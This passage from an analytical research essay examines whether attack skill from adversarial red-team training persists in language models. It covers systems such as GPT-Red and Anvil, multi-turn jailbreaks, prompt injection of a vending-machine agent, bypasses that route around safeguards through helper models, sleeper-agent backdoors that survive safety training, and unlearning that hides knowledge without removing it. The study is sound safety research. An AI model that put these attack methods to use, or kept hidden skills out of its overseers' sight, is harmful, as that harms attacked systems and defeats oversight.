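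Another result in the same paper suggests that the baseline might not be far below the trained models' rates. On a benchmark of undisguised harmful requests, the ordinary Qwen models gave harmful answers 11.9% of the time at the smaller size and 4.0% at the larger. That benchmark used different requests and a different judge, so these rates can't be subtracted from 18% and 9%. But some of Self-RedTeam's successes may have come from requests that needed no skilful attack.

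Liu and colleagues compared a trained attacker with an untrained one but did not measure how often the attacks succeeded. La Malfa and colleagues measured success but did not test an untrained attacker. Adding ordinary Qwen to the 100-request test for comparison would take little work.

### Trained and untrained attackers compared

*Reflections and Fragments*, which uses separate adapters, comes closest to measuring residual skill. La Malfa and colleagues trained attackers to spread a harmful goal over several messages that each look innocent. They then had the base model attack an unmodified copy of itself, with and without the attacker's adapter. The table gives the share of conversations in which the attack succeeded, first without the adapter and then with it. The figures with the adapter are averages over three checkpoints.

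| Base model | Held-out requests of the training type | AdvBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 (35 billion) | 17.0% → 29.0% | 22.4% → 26.4% | 15.4% → 17.8% |
| Gemma 4 (26 billion) | 63.0% → 74.3% | 69.9% → 80.3% | 42.1% → 50.8% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite (16 billion) | 7.5% → 17.3% | 6.0% → 8.1% | 6.0% → 8.4% |

Training improved the attacker in every case, by 10 to 12 points on requests like those in training and by 2 to 10 points on the two outside benchmarks, AdvBench and WildJailbreak. Only Gemma's gains on the outside benchmarks were statistically significant at all three checkpoints. Qwen's were significant at one checkpoint on AdvBench and at none on WildJailbreak. The highest achievable score on WildJailbreak is also low, because many of its goals cannot be divided into innocent-looking parts.

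Some of the improvement isn't attack skill in the intended sense. Before attack training, the DeepSeek model often copied the harmful request word for word or left parts of its private reasoning in the message, so learning to avoid these errors would raise its score. For Qwen and Gemma, another copy of the base model judged the conversations, and an attacker could learn what that judge tends to score highly. More importantly, the gains are in the attacker's adapter, which a developer can leave off. The results show that a short training run can add to a model's attack skill, but not how much of that skill a defender that shares the attacker's weights would keep.

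*AgentSafeEvo* (2026) reports a larger gain. It trains attackers and defenders for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with software tools. Against the original defender, the starting attacker succeeded 55.81% of the time and the final attacker 92.59%. The starting attacker had already learned from written examples, so this 37-point gain came from the contest with the defender. The final attacker also did better than the starting one against other target models. Against the final defender it succeeded 49.82% of the time, which again shows how much the success rate depends on the target.

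### What counts as a success

How successes are counted can matter as much as the target. Paulus and colleagues let their attacker write ten prompts for each harmful goal and counted the goal as reached if any of them worked. By this rule, it performed about as well as established automated methods that search for an attack over many steps, although it wrote its prompts without any search. This suggests that training can replace some of the search, but allowing ten attempts at each goal also raises the success rate, whatever the attacker's skill.

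The quality of the harmful answer matters too. *CHASE* (2026) follows an attacker through three rounds against a defender that improves each time. The attacker's raw success rate rose from 51% to 62% and then to 76%, but its score on StrongREJECT, which grades how useful a harmful answer would be, fell from 0.47 to 0.24 and then to 0.22. The answers also became less convincing, dropping from 4.79 to 2.38 on a five-point scale. A test that recorded only whether the defender gave way would have missed this decline in quality.

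### GPT-Red and the generality of attack skill

Most of these attackers are small models that trained for a few hours. GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5 and trained with far more computing power, so it gives a better idea of what attack training can achieve.

GPT-Red attacks in a realistic setting. In a typical exercise, a defender does a job for a user, and GPT-Red may alter one thing the defender reads, such as a search result, an email or a few unimportant files. It can test drafts on the defender a limited number of times before submitting a final version, and sometimes it sees everything the defender did in response. Wallace and colleagues give no reward for an attack that breaks the rules of the exercise, which discourages GPT-Red from winning by means a real attacker wouldn't have.

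The ability to test drafts is valuable in itself. Wallace and colleagues experimented with a different attacker, a helpful-only model (trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones). It did better when it revised one attack over several queries than when it made the same number of independent attempts, especially when it had many queries.

OpenAI tested whether GPT-Red's skill extends beyond its training by recreating a 2025 competition in which people had written indirect prompt injections. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training, and the target was GPT-5.1. According to OpenAI's announcement, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the human testers in 13%. GPT-Red's training does not account for the whole gap, since GPT-5.5 also outperformed the humans once it could test its drafts. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find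 kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not.

Further evidence of general skill comes from a task about conflicting instructions, on which Wallace and colleagues tested successive checkpoints of an attacker against earlier and later checkpoints of its defender. Later attackers did better against almost all of the defenders, including old ones. An attacker that had only adapted to its latest opponent would probably have lost some of its ability against earlier ones. Attackers trained against a fixed model did well mainly against that model.

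The ability to find attacks is more general than the individual attacks. In an early run, Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, and the attacks that worked on one defender did not always work on the other eight. They conclude that the attacker had learned to examine each opponent and adapt to its weaknesses. If so, part of its skill is investigating a target, and replaying its old attacks against a new model would underestimate what it could do to that model.

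The breadth of the attack skill seems to depend on the number of opponents. When Wallace and colleagues used a single defender in preliminary experiments, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, and adding more defenders made its attacks more varied. In Self-RedTeam, the attacker's only opponent is itself, since attacker and defender share weights. This is a reason to expect a narrower skill than GPT-Red's, although nobody has compared the two directly.

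GPT-Red has also attacked a system in daily use, an AI agent built by Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent talks to customers, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red received a description of the agent and practised on a simulation. It then achieved all three of its objectives against the real agent, which were to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to have the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. This is a single case, and the simulation closely resembled the real system, but the skill did carry over to a target that OpenAI had not built for the training.

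These results mostly concern prompt injection. GPT-Red had less training in attacks that use images, attacks that develop over a conversation, and jailbreaks that seek forbidden information. Whether its skill is equally general in those areas is unknown.

### Why GPT-Red's results do not measure GPT-5.6

OpenAI has published many measurements of how well GPT-5.6 learned to resist GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. In the recreated competition, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts against GPT-5.6 succeed. These figures all describe GPT-5.6 as a target, and a model could be very hard to attack without being especially good at attacking others.

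GPT-5.6 earned no reward for writing GPT-Red's attacks, which is some reason to expect that the attacks added little to its own attack skill. It may still have learned something indirectly, because a model that becomes good at recognising attacks may also better understand what makes them work.

The right test would put GPT-5.6 in GPT-Red's role and compare it with a version of GPT-5.6 that had the same training without GPT-Red's attacks. OpenAI has published no such test. Comparing GPT-5.6 with GPT-5.5 would not show whether the attacks left a usable skill behind, because the two models differ in much besides their exposure to them.

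## How much the training adds to what capable models can already do

Residual skill compares a finished model with its own earlier version, but a misuser would compare it with whatever else is available. If another model, a privately trained attacker or a list of published attacks would work as well for the same effort, leftover attack skill adds little danger, however much of it the training produced. This counterfactual argument is the best reason not to worry much about adversarial-role training. It can take the same form as the definition of residual skill:

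U = S(finished model) − S(best alternative)

U is the advantage a misuser gets from the finished model, and S is again the attack success rate at equal effort, including money and time. Suppose training raises a model's success rate from 10% to 25%, while another model that anyone can download succeeds 24% of the time. The residual skill is 15 percentage points, but the misuser gains only 1 point over the downloadable model.

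If the starting model is public, it is one of the alternatives, so U cannot be larger than the residual skill R. In that case, a developer who finds almost no residual skill doesn't need to examine the other alternatives. If the developer never released the starting model, U can be larger than R, because the finished model may be better than anything public for reasons unrelated to attack training.

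How much a given advantage helps also depends on how many attempts the misuser can make. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average. Raising p from 10% to 25% reduces that average from ten attempts to four, which hardly matters to someone who can easily try again. It matters more if the target's provider closes an account after five attempts, because the chance of at least one success then rises from 41% to 76%. If the weaker attacker has no chance against a target, extra attempts don't help.

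### A capable model without attack training

The most direct evidence is OpenAI's comparison of GPT-Red with GPT-5.5, the model it was trained from. GPT-5.5 could already rival human red-teamers. In a further test, Wallace and colleagues gave both models ten new scenarios in which they had to make a coding agent running on GPT-5.4 mini leak data. Each model could choose which scenario to work on next and apply what it had learned from the others. For the same amount of generated text, the two made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding attacks.

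Ten scenarios and three runs per attacker are a small sample, but the results matter for the counterfactual argument. Very expensive attack training added almost nothing to what GPT-5.5 could already do against easy targets, but against hard ones it led to results that GPT-5.5 did not match by working longer.

Part of GPT-Red's advantage may come from persistence. In the recreated 2025 competition, it tended to query the defender more often than GPT-5.5 did, and better instructions might get an untrained model to do the same. But GPT-Red also succeeded more often at the same number of queries, so persistence can't explain the whole advantage.

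Wallace and colleagues also have indirect evidence that training improves attackers, from a smaller experiment on conflicting instructions. Defenders became more robust when they trained against a self-play attacker than against a frozen model prompted to write attacks, even when the frozen model could test and refine its attacks. The trained attackers had presumably found weaknesses that the prompted ones missed.

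Anthropic's experience better supports the argument for calm. In November 2026 the company published Anvil, a system in which Claude searches for jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) describes the result without naming the system. The company compared Anvil with participants in bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find weaknesses. The targets were three generations of classifiers, separate models that screen conversations for help with biological weapons. Across 24 pairings of a question with a classifier, Anvil beat the best human submission in 23 and equalled it in one. Anvil took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

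Anthropic's account mentions no special training for this work. According to 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anvil runs many independent Claude sessions in parallel and relies mainly on Claude's own reasoning and ability to act as an agent. Researchers can also supply starting strategies. Neither account rules out attack training, but if there was none, a general-purpose model with good tools can already outperform skilled people at this task.

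Anvil did so mostly by working faster and more thoroughly. In a test of whether attackers could extract a model's hidden reasoning, it found the first substantial leak after 435 requests, while human experts needed about 102,200. Each side's worst leaks were about equally severe. Anthropic sorted the biology attacks into 54 kinds of strategy. Anvil and the human testers both used 30 of them, the humans alone used another 18, and Anvil alone used the other 6. Anvil scored higher on average with 21 of the 30 shared strategies. A capable model therefore seems to rediscover much of what people know about attacking and to apply it more effectively.

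Attack training may be more likely to produce something new, although others may find it too. GPT-Red discovered a class of attack that its developers had not seen before, but Wallace and colleagues report that another research group independently discovered the same class at about the same time.

Anvil also had tools that an outsider would lack, for probing the classifier's scores and exploring complex strategies. An older internal system without these tools completed 75 of 124 cybersecurity tasks on a similar budget, while Anvil completed 118. The two systems may have used different Claude models, so the tools may not account for the whole difference. Still, an outsider who used the same model as Anvil but saw only a refusal or an answer would probably do worse.

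### Better models make better attackers

智东西 reports that Anthropic found Anvil generally succeeded more often when it ran on a stronger Claude model. Older results fit this pattern. In Scale AI's *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* (2025), two models from 2024 came close to human red-teamers with prompting alone, while a third could not do the red-teaming. Promptfoo's vulnerability database describes a later study in which four off-the-shelf reasoning models, two of them open-weight, got past the safeguards of most of the models they attacked. These experiments used different targets and scoring rules, so they can't establish how fast attack skill grows with general capability.

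If the pattern holds, every general improvement in public models raises the baseline, so the attack skill left in an older model loses value even if nobody removes it. But the gain from attack training doesn't necessarily shrink as models improve. GPT-Red started from OpenAI's best model at the time and still improved a great deal.

The adapter experiments in *Reflections and Fragments* suggest that a similar gain can help a weak model more. Attack training raised Gemma 4's success rate by about 11 percentage points, from 63.0% of conversations, and DeepSeek-V2-Lite's by about 10 points, from 7.5%. If every conversation had the same chance of success, Gemma would need 1.3 conversations per success instead of 1.6, and DeepSeek about 6 instead of 13. Untrained Gemma still did better than trained DeepSeek, at least on those tests, so residual skill in a weak model matters little while a much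 stronger model is just as easy to get.

### Which capable models a misuser can use

Anthropic can run Claude as an attacker with its safeguards off, which the public can't do. When Anthropic left the attacking model's own safeguards on, they blocked up to 97% of red-teaming sessions, usually at the first request. A determined misuser would look for ways around them, but Anvil's results still overstate what Claude offers an ordinary customer. The same safeguards would also limit that customer's access to any skill left over from attack training.

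The realistic alternative is therefore often an open-weight model, with its refusals removed if necessary. Skye and Eam (2026), in *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, tested a public copy of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 from which someone had removed the refusals. Their automated grader found harmful assistance in 470 of 663 judgments, compared with 26 of 663 for the official release. This measures only willingness to help, but that is what a misuser lacks when a closed model refuses to write attacks. Some open-weight models hardly need their refusals removed. Reddy (2025), in *Jailbreaking Aligned LLMs, Reasoning Models & Agents*, found that DeepSeek-R1 complied readily with harmful requests and was also good at writing jailbreaks for other models.

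Skilled people switch to a less protected model when they can. Anthropic asked outside experts to make its safeguarded models carry out simulated cyberattacks. The experts reported success in 11 of the 22 pairings of task and model they tried, but inspection showed that nine of these successes had relied on a helper model with weaker safeguards, or none, to write or run the attack code. Anthropic didn't count those nine because it was testing whether the protected model would do all the work, but a real attacker would have no reason to avoid using a helper model.

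### Training an attacker independently

A misuser who can't find a good enough attacker model could train one, which is cheap for small models. A typical Self-RedTeam run takes 8 to 16 GPU-hours and would cost $32 to $64 at an assumed rental price of $4 per GPU-hour.

In *The Attacker in the Mirror*, attackers with their own adapters needed about as much computing as Self-RedTeam's and succeeded more often. Anyone who could run a released Self-RedTeam model might therefore be able to train a stronger attacker from the same public base for a similar sum. The attack skill left in the released model would mainly save them labour.

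That labour is probably the larger burden. Someone has to assemble the data, choose a judge, write the training code and recover from failed runs. But AI agents are taking over some of this work. Skye and Eam gave GPT-6.1 Sol twelve hours and a server with one GPU to restore safe behaviour to the altered Gemma model. It wrote the training examples, trained a series of adapters and used the results of each to design the next. A commercial agent might well refuse to train an attacker, and making a model refuse is a different task from making it attack. Even so, small-scale fine-tuning no longer requires a person who knows how to do every step.

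Attack training can greatly improve a weak model's ability to attack. *David vs. Goliath* (2026) describes an attacker, trained from an off-the-shelf open-weight model, that succeeded on 67.0% of very hard held-out tasks, compared with a baseline of 1.7%. Someone with some technical ability and harmful intent could therefore train a strong attacker without waiting for a developer to release a model that retains the skill.

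GPT-Red's training, by contrast, needed a very large computing budget, a strong starting model, a collection of robust defenders to practise on, and a wide range of realistic tasks, many of them adapted from OpenAI's ordinary training. The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models* quotes Chris Choquette-Choo, one of GPT-Red's developers, as saying that training such an attacker is "not a trivial thing that someone could easily do". The resources involved support his statement, although OpenAI had an interest in reassuring people about a method it was about to publish.

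Few criminal groups could pay for such a run, and most could not get the starting model, so access to GPT-Red's weights would give them something they could not make. A government or a large AI company might be able to build an equivalent, so the weights would mostly save them time and money. It is unclear how much skill a misuser could get from a training run that costs far more than $50 but far less than this one, say $100,000.

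### Published attacks

Copying a published attack takes the least effort, but it works only until the defender's developer responds. Wallace and colleagues found, after correcting one grading error, that GPT-5.6 resisted every human-written attack from the 2025 competition. GPT-Red's attacks also lose some of their effectiveness. The Next Web reports that more than 90% of its strongest attacks worked against an older GPT-5 model and fewer than 23% against GPT-5.6.

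Other developers' models follow the same trend. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) covers 7,826 harmful requests and counts a success only when at least two of three judge models confirm it. Fixed methods of disguising a request had almost stopped working on both models, and most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adapt to the target's replies. Some attacks from a few years ago still work, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview with Adam Gleave of the research group FAR.AI. But attacks developed on open models now carry over less well to closed ones, as companies' training methods diverge.

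A developer that learns of one attack can also defend against others like it. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes tests by American and British government teams, which found weaknesses before and after release. One of their reports led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards to address a whole class of attack.

Anvil provides the clearest comparison between having a stock of attacks and being able to write new ones. As Anthropic improved the classifiers that protect its models' hidden reasoning, the share of replayed attacks that got through fell from 31.5% to 0.4%, according to 智东西. Anvil, which could adapt, still got through, but it needed about three times as many requests to obtain a substantial leak in half of its sessions. The number rose from 2,631 against an early version of Opus 5.5's safeguards to 9,003 against the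 current version, and from 1,254 to 3,764 for Fable 5.1.

Published attacks are therefore a poor substitute for attack skill when the target's developer keeps improving its safeguards. They are a much better substitute for a target that doesn't change, such as a downloaded copy of an open-weight model. An attack that works on such a copy will keep working, so a misuser may only need to find one online.

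Models can also use published attacks to develop new ones. In *Claudini*, general-purpose coding agents with access to more than 30 published methods devised better ones, which succeeded up to 80% of the time against one safety model, compared with less than 50% for existing methods. A misuser's best alternative to an attack-trained model may therefore be a capable model combined with published research, and testing either alone would underestimate what the two can do together.

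### Who would gain from the leftover skill

The added skill would probably be small in the models researchers have published the most detail about. Self-RedTeam's models are small and started from public ones, and someone who wanted to misuse them could train a better attacker of the same size for less than $100. People who can download a model but can't train one might gain a little more, though they too can choose a stronger model that doesn't refuse. The skill would also add little against easy or outdated targets, or in a closed model whose provider blocks requests to write attacks.

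The gain could be large if a developer gives a strong model attack training on GPT-Red's scale and its weights become available through release or theft. People who can run such a model but could never pay to train it would gain most, especially if they want to attack well-defended systems that allow only a few attempts. OpenAI could keep its attacker private, but a developer that trained a single model to both attack and defend at that scale could not release the model without also releasing the attacker.

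## Whether later training removes a skill or only hides it

Developers usually train a model further before releasing it, teaching it to refuse harmful requests, to be more useful, and sometimes to forget particular material. If any of this later training removed the attack skill, a developer could train one model as both attacker and defender and still release it without that skill.

When a finished model no longer writes attacks, the skill may be gone or merely out of sight. The difference lies in the cost of getting it back. A suppressed skill is hidden and cheap to restore, while a removed one costs about as much to restore as to learn afresh. A ratio expresses this:

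q = cost of restoring the skill ÷ cost of learning it afresh

Measuring q means training the finished model and a model that never had adversarial-role training, by the same method, until both reach the same level of attack success. The value of q is the number of training steps the finished model needs divided by the number the other model needs. Suppose the other model needs 1,000 steps. If the finished model needs 50, q is 0.05 and later training only suppressed the skill. If it needs 900, q is 0.9 and later training removed most of the skill.

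### A thin layer over an intact ability

Later training could overwrite the weights that carried out the skill, leaving nothing to recover. It could also leave those weights mostly intact and add a small change that keeps the model from using them. Or it could teach the model to attack only when it sees a cue, such as the attacker's role instruction. A tester who asked for attacks without giving the cue might get the same refusals in all three cases.

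Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, looked for such changes in models small enough to examine in detail. In one experiment, a model first learned to count certain letters in a string, and was then trained further to count only the letter b. In one version, the training strings always contained exactly one more b than a, so the model could succeed by counting the a's and adding one. It became worse at its original task of counting a's, but deleting 5 to 15 neurons largely restored that ability. The original computation was still there, and a small added part, which Jain and colleagues call a wrapper, had changed its result. This was clearest when the later training used a small learning rate, as fine-tuning commonly does, so that each step changed the weights only slightly.

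Jain and colleagues also retrained the models on the original task. When the original training had included a lot of the later task, the lost ability returned within 100 to 1,000 steps. When it had included very little, recovery took about 3,000 steps. A comparison model that had learned to count only b's needed about 4,500 steps to learn to count a's. The ratio q was therefore roughly 0.02 to 0.2 in the first case and 0.7 in the second, so an ability isn't always quick to restore after fine-tuning.

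In a second experiment, Jain and colleagues took small language models that had learned to write simple stories with plot twists and fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. They then retrained these models to write twists again, and trained a control model that had never seen a story with a twist to do the same. The table gives the share of stories with a twist for the control and for the two fine-tuned models that began at the same level.

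| Model | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists learned, then trained away (first learning rate) | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Twists learned, then trained away (second learning rate) | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Never trained on twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Nearly all the percentages in this experiment are multiples of one sixteenth, so each probably comes from about 16 stories and could easily be off by ten points or more. But the models' prediction errors support the same conclusion. On stories with twists, the fine-tuned models' error fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the control never reached. After 3,000 steps, the control wrote twists about as often as the others, so a tester who looked only then would have missed the difference.

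### How long an unused skill lasts

An ability that survives one round of fine-tuning might still fade under more. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, using an artificial grammar to test separately whether a model writes with a rule and whether it can still interpret that rule when reading. After a model had learned the whole grammar, they trained it further on sequences that used only half of the rules. The share of its output that used the other half soon fell from about 50% to nearly zero, but its internal representation of those rules hardly changed until it had trained for orders of magnitude more steps. In the meantime, it could still read text written with the abandoned rules and predict what came next.

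The two processes depend differently on the learning rate, η:

time until the behaviour stops ∝ 1/η

time until the representation decays ∝ 1/η²

Training pushes the weights in a consistent direction to stop the behaviour, so t steps at learning rate η cover a distance of about ηt. After the behaviour stops, the representation behind it decays slowly, which Luo and colleagues attribute to random drift. Random steps partly cancel out, so t of them cover only about η√t. Covering a distance d therefore takes about d/η steps when training pushes consistently and d²/η² when the weights drift. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth makes the behaviour last ten times as many steps and the representation a hundred times as many. A short safety run with small steps could thus easily stop a model from writing attacks without coming near the point where it forgets how.

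Luo and colleagues saw a similar gap between behaviour and representation in a model that learned two natural languages and was then trained on only one of them. In an example from more practical training, models fine-tuned to reason in Greek seemed to lose common sense, but *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that the ability was intact and only its expression in long answers had changed.

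How fast a model forgets also depends on the method of training. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill and left scores on earlier tasks almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning made similar gains at the cost of earlier abilities. The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from its original ones, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

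KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y | x) · log( π₀(y | x) / π(y | x) )

Here π₀ is the original model, π is the fine-tuned one, and the sum runs over possible answers y to a prompt x. The divergence is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability. The divergence, averaged over the new task's prompts, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition network and 71% in the language models.

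Reinforcement learning keeps this divergence small because it adjusts the probabilities of answers the model already gives, whereas supervised examples can pull the model towards text it would rarely write. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar explanation using Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. Removing the explicit penalty for drifting from the original model made little difference in most of their runs, so the protection of earlier abilities seems to come from training on the model's own current outputs. Supervised training could provide much of the same protection if the model wrote new training examples at the start of each pass through the data.

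This makes later reinforcement learning on coding or mathematics unlikely to erase a model's attack skill. It also suggests that in a system such as Self-RedTeam, reinforcement learning probably raised the probability of attacks the original model could already write, rather than building a new ability. If so, the added skill may be a modest change that is easy to reverse and just as easy for someone else to reproduce. This reasoning applies less well to GPT-Red, because it discovered a new class of attack.

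Training a model to refuse acts more directly on attack writing than training it on mathematics does, because each refusal takes the place of an attack. But reinforcement learning can penalise only the attacks that the model writes during training. If the model already refuses 999 of every 1,000 requests for an attack, 10,000 training samples contain about ten attacks to penalise. Once the model refuses almost every request, training does little more to weaken the skill, which could still be largely intact.

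Developers also work to prevent forgetting, since they don't want safety training to make a model worse at other tasks. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) finds that a model with enough capacity can keep its earlier abilities by rehearsing text that it generated itself, though most of the experiments used models with 46 million parameters or fewer. Luo and colleagues delayed or prevented the slow decay by pulling the weights back towards their pre-fine-tuning values. Such methods preserve whatever the reference model could do, so a developer who anchors later training to the attack-trained checkpoint would tend to preserve the attack skill. Using the model from before attack training as the reference would instead work against that skill.

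Ordinary training erodes some abilities much more than others. *CapTrack* (2026), a study of what models lose in later training, found that instruction fine-tuning lowered Llama models' performance across languages by up to 29.4% but barely affected their comprehension of text in context. Training on preferences between pairs of answers, another common method, made Llama models somewhat less likely to refuse unsafe requests. If only refusals hide an attack skill, further training meant just to make the model more useful could therefore uncover it.

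### Skills that appear only on cue

When the same weights are trained to both attack and defend, the role instruction gives the model an unusually clear cue about when to attack. A model trained this way could behave perfectly in ordinary conversation and still have all of its attack skill.

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues built "sleeper agents", models that behaved normally until they met a trigger and then pursued a harmful goal. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the harmful behaviour could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and even adversarial training designed to remove it. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they looked safer in testing while the behaviour remained.

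Unlike someone looking for a sleeper agent, the developer of a shared-weight model knows the cue, which is the attacker's role instruction. The developer could train the model to refuse when given that instruction. But the sleeper-agent result suggests that the model might learn to refuse only that instruction or close variants of it, and still write attacks when another wording calls for the same role.

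Research on inoculation prompting gives a concrete example of this risk. Inoculation prompting is a way to train a model on flawed data without teaching it the flaw as a general habit. The developer includes an instruction in the training examples that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leaves it out when the model goes into use. The model should then have less of a tendency to behave that way by default. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that the method reduced unwanted behaviour in ordinary use, but that other prompts could bring it back fairly easily. Even telling a model trained on insecure code that it writes secure code brought the behaviour back.

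In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on harmful advice about medicine, law, finance, security or extreme sports, with an added instruction to be malicious. They then asked the models questions on unrelated subjects and counted an answer as misaligned if a judge model rated it poorly aligned but reasonably coherent. The smaller models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without any instruction and 48.1% of the time with the training instruction restored.

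Some of that increase may be obedience, since even an ordinary model may behave badly when told to be malicious. Less direct prompts, such as one about unusual tips, also raised the rate, which is harder to explain as obedience.

To find out which prompts bring the behaviour back, Kwon and colleagues compared the model's internal state just before it answered with its average state on the training examples. The closer the two were, the more strongly a prompt tended to restore the behaviour. The rank correlation was 0.89 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.77 for the larger one, compared with 0.67 and 0.51 for similarity of meaning alone. In a second experiment, in which the trained habit was writing in capital letters, the internal comparison reached at least 0.90, while similarity of meaning did not help predict the behaviour's return. These correlations do not show that the internal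 state causes the behaviour. Still, developers have good reason not to rely on keeping a role instruction secret, because a prompt with quite different words may put the model in much the same state.

A more distinctive cue only partly confines the unwanted trait to prompts that contain the cue. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) added a password to the inoculation instruction. The correct password brought out the trait most strongly, but the trait also appeared with a wrong password or none.

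Kwon and colleagues also describe earlier work by Dubiński and others, who tested apparent cures for misaligned behaviour, including inoculation, mixing harmless examples into the training data, and fine-tuning on harmless data afterwards. Each method made the behaviour less frequent on standard tests, but each could leave behaviour that returned in contexts resembling the original training. Fine-tuning on harmless data is close to what a developer does when making an attack-trained model more useful, so a good result on standard tests would be weak evidence that the attack skill had gone.

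These studies mostly concern a model's inclinations, such as whether it gives malicious advice, but writing a successful attack also takes ability. A cue can fully restore a model's willingness to attack, and the attacks can still be poor. The comparison therefore supports the idea that a role instruction can hide a skill, but it provides little evidence of how good the hidden skill would be.

### Training a model to forget

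Unlearning takes aim at the unwanted knowledge itself. The developer collects a forget set, which contains material the model should no longer be able to use, and a retain set, which represents everything it should keep. Training then minimises a combined loss:

L(θ) = L_retain(θ) + λ · L_forget(θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, and λ sets the priority of forgetting relative to keeping the rest. L_retain is usually the standard prediction error on the retain set. Methods differ mainly in L_forget. Gradient difference reverses the usual objective on the forget set, so the model gets worse at predicting it. Maximum-entropy methods train the model to treat every possible next word as equally likely. Representation misdirection scrambles the model's internal activations on the forget set and keeps them steady on everything else.

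In each case, the loss depends only on what the model computes now, not on how hard the knowledge would be to restore. A wrapper that blocks access to the knowledge can therefore lower the loss as much as erasing it would. If the wrapper requires a smaller change to the weights, training will probably produce it first.

Relearning tests were designed to detect knowledge that training has hidden rather than removed. The tester splits the facts that the model should have forgotten into two groups, T and V, so that knowing T doesn't help anyone work out V. The tester then retrains the model on T and asks about V. Since the retraining contained none of the answers, a large improvement on V must come from knowledge that was still in the weights.

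Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, expressed the result as a recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy on V of the original model after retraining

The recovery rate was above 88% for information the models had learned in pretraining, so unlearning had hidden most of it rather than removing it. Retraining still brought back the unlearned facts even when stronger unlearning considerably damaged what the model was supposed to keep.

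On multiple-choice questions, guessing alone produces a recovery rate above zero. Suppose the original model answers 70% of four-choice questions correctly. A model that knew nothing would get about 25% right by guessing, for a recovery rate of about 36%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean 62% correct, or roughly four-fifths of the way from guessing to the original score.

The test also doesn't transfer directly to attack skill. Recovering the facts in V is evidence of hidden knowledge because the facts in T could not have taught them. Attacks are related to one another, so if a tester retrains a model on some attacks and it gets better at writing others, the retraining may have taught it to attack. The tester has to compare the finished model with one that never had attack training, as Jain and colleagues did with their stories. Only a difference in how quickly the two improve would be evidence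 that later training had left the skill in place.

### Building a model that never had the skill

If unlearning tends to leave knowledge in a model's weights, a developer could move the desired behaviour into a new model through distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher's outputs. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied an unlearning method to a teacher, then trained a randomly initialised student to imitate it. The idea is that the student learns the teacher's visible behaviour but not its hidden ability. They tested this with three unlearning methods on models trained on Korean and English, and on others trained on arithmetic and English. They compared how quickly the student and the teacher relearned the forgotten ability, and used models never trained on the unwanted material as the standard for true removal.

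Each student went through as many training steps as the original model had in pretraining. That is affordable for a small research model, but for a leading commercial model it would mean paying again for much of pretraining, the most expensive part of development.

Adversarial-role training may allow a version that takes less compute. The developer already has the model from before that training, which lacks the added attack skill. The developer could have the finished defender answer a large set of ordinary and harmful prompts, then fine-tune the earlier model on those answers. As with a separately trained defender, the attacker's reward would never have changed the released weights. There is some reason to think the copy would keep most of what the defender learned. When Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned a fresh model on the outputs of one trained by reinforcement learning, the fresh model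 matched the original on the new task and forgot as little. Nobody appears to have tried this with a model that had learned to attack. The copy would still need a relearning test, in case the defender's answers also passed on some of the attack skill.

Filtering keeps dangerous material out of the pretraining data, so the model doesn't learn it in the first place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) presents this as a way to give open-weight models safeguards that resist tampering. If a model never learned a dangerous fact, retraining has no hidden copy to uncover, so a misuser has to supply the fact from somewhere else.

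The case for filtering pretraining data is weaker for attack skill, because removing published jailbreaks does nothing about the skill that the attacker's reward creates later. The equivalent measure would be to train the attacker as a separate model or adapter.

A developer could also train a model specifically to resist retraining. During training, the program repeatedly simulates what a misuser might do, by fine-tuning a temporary copy of the model on the unwanted skill. It then adjusts the original weights so that the copy learns poorly:

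minimise over θ: L_useful(θ) − λ · L_skill(A(θ))

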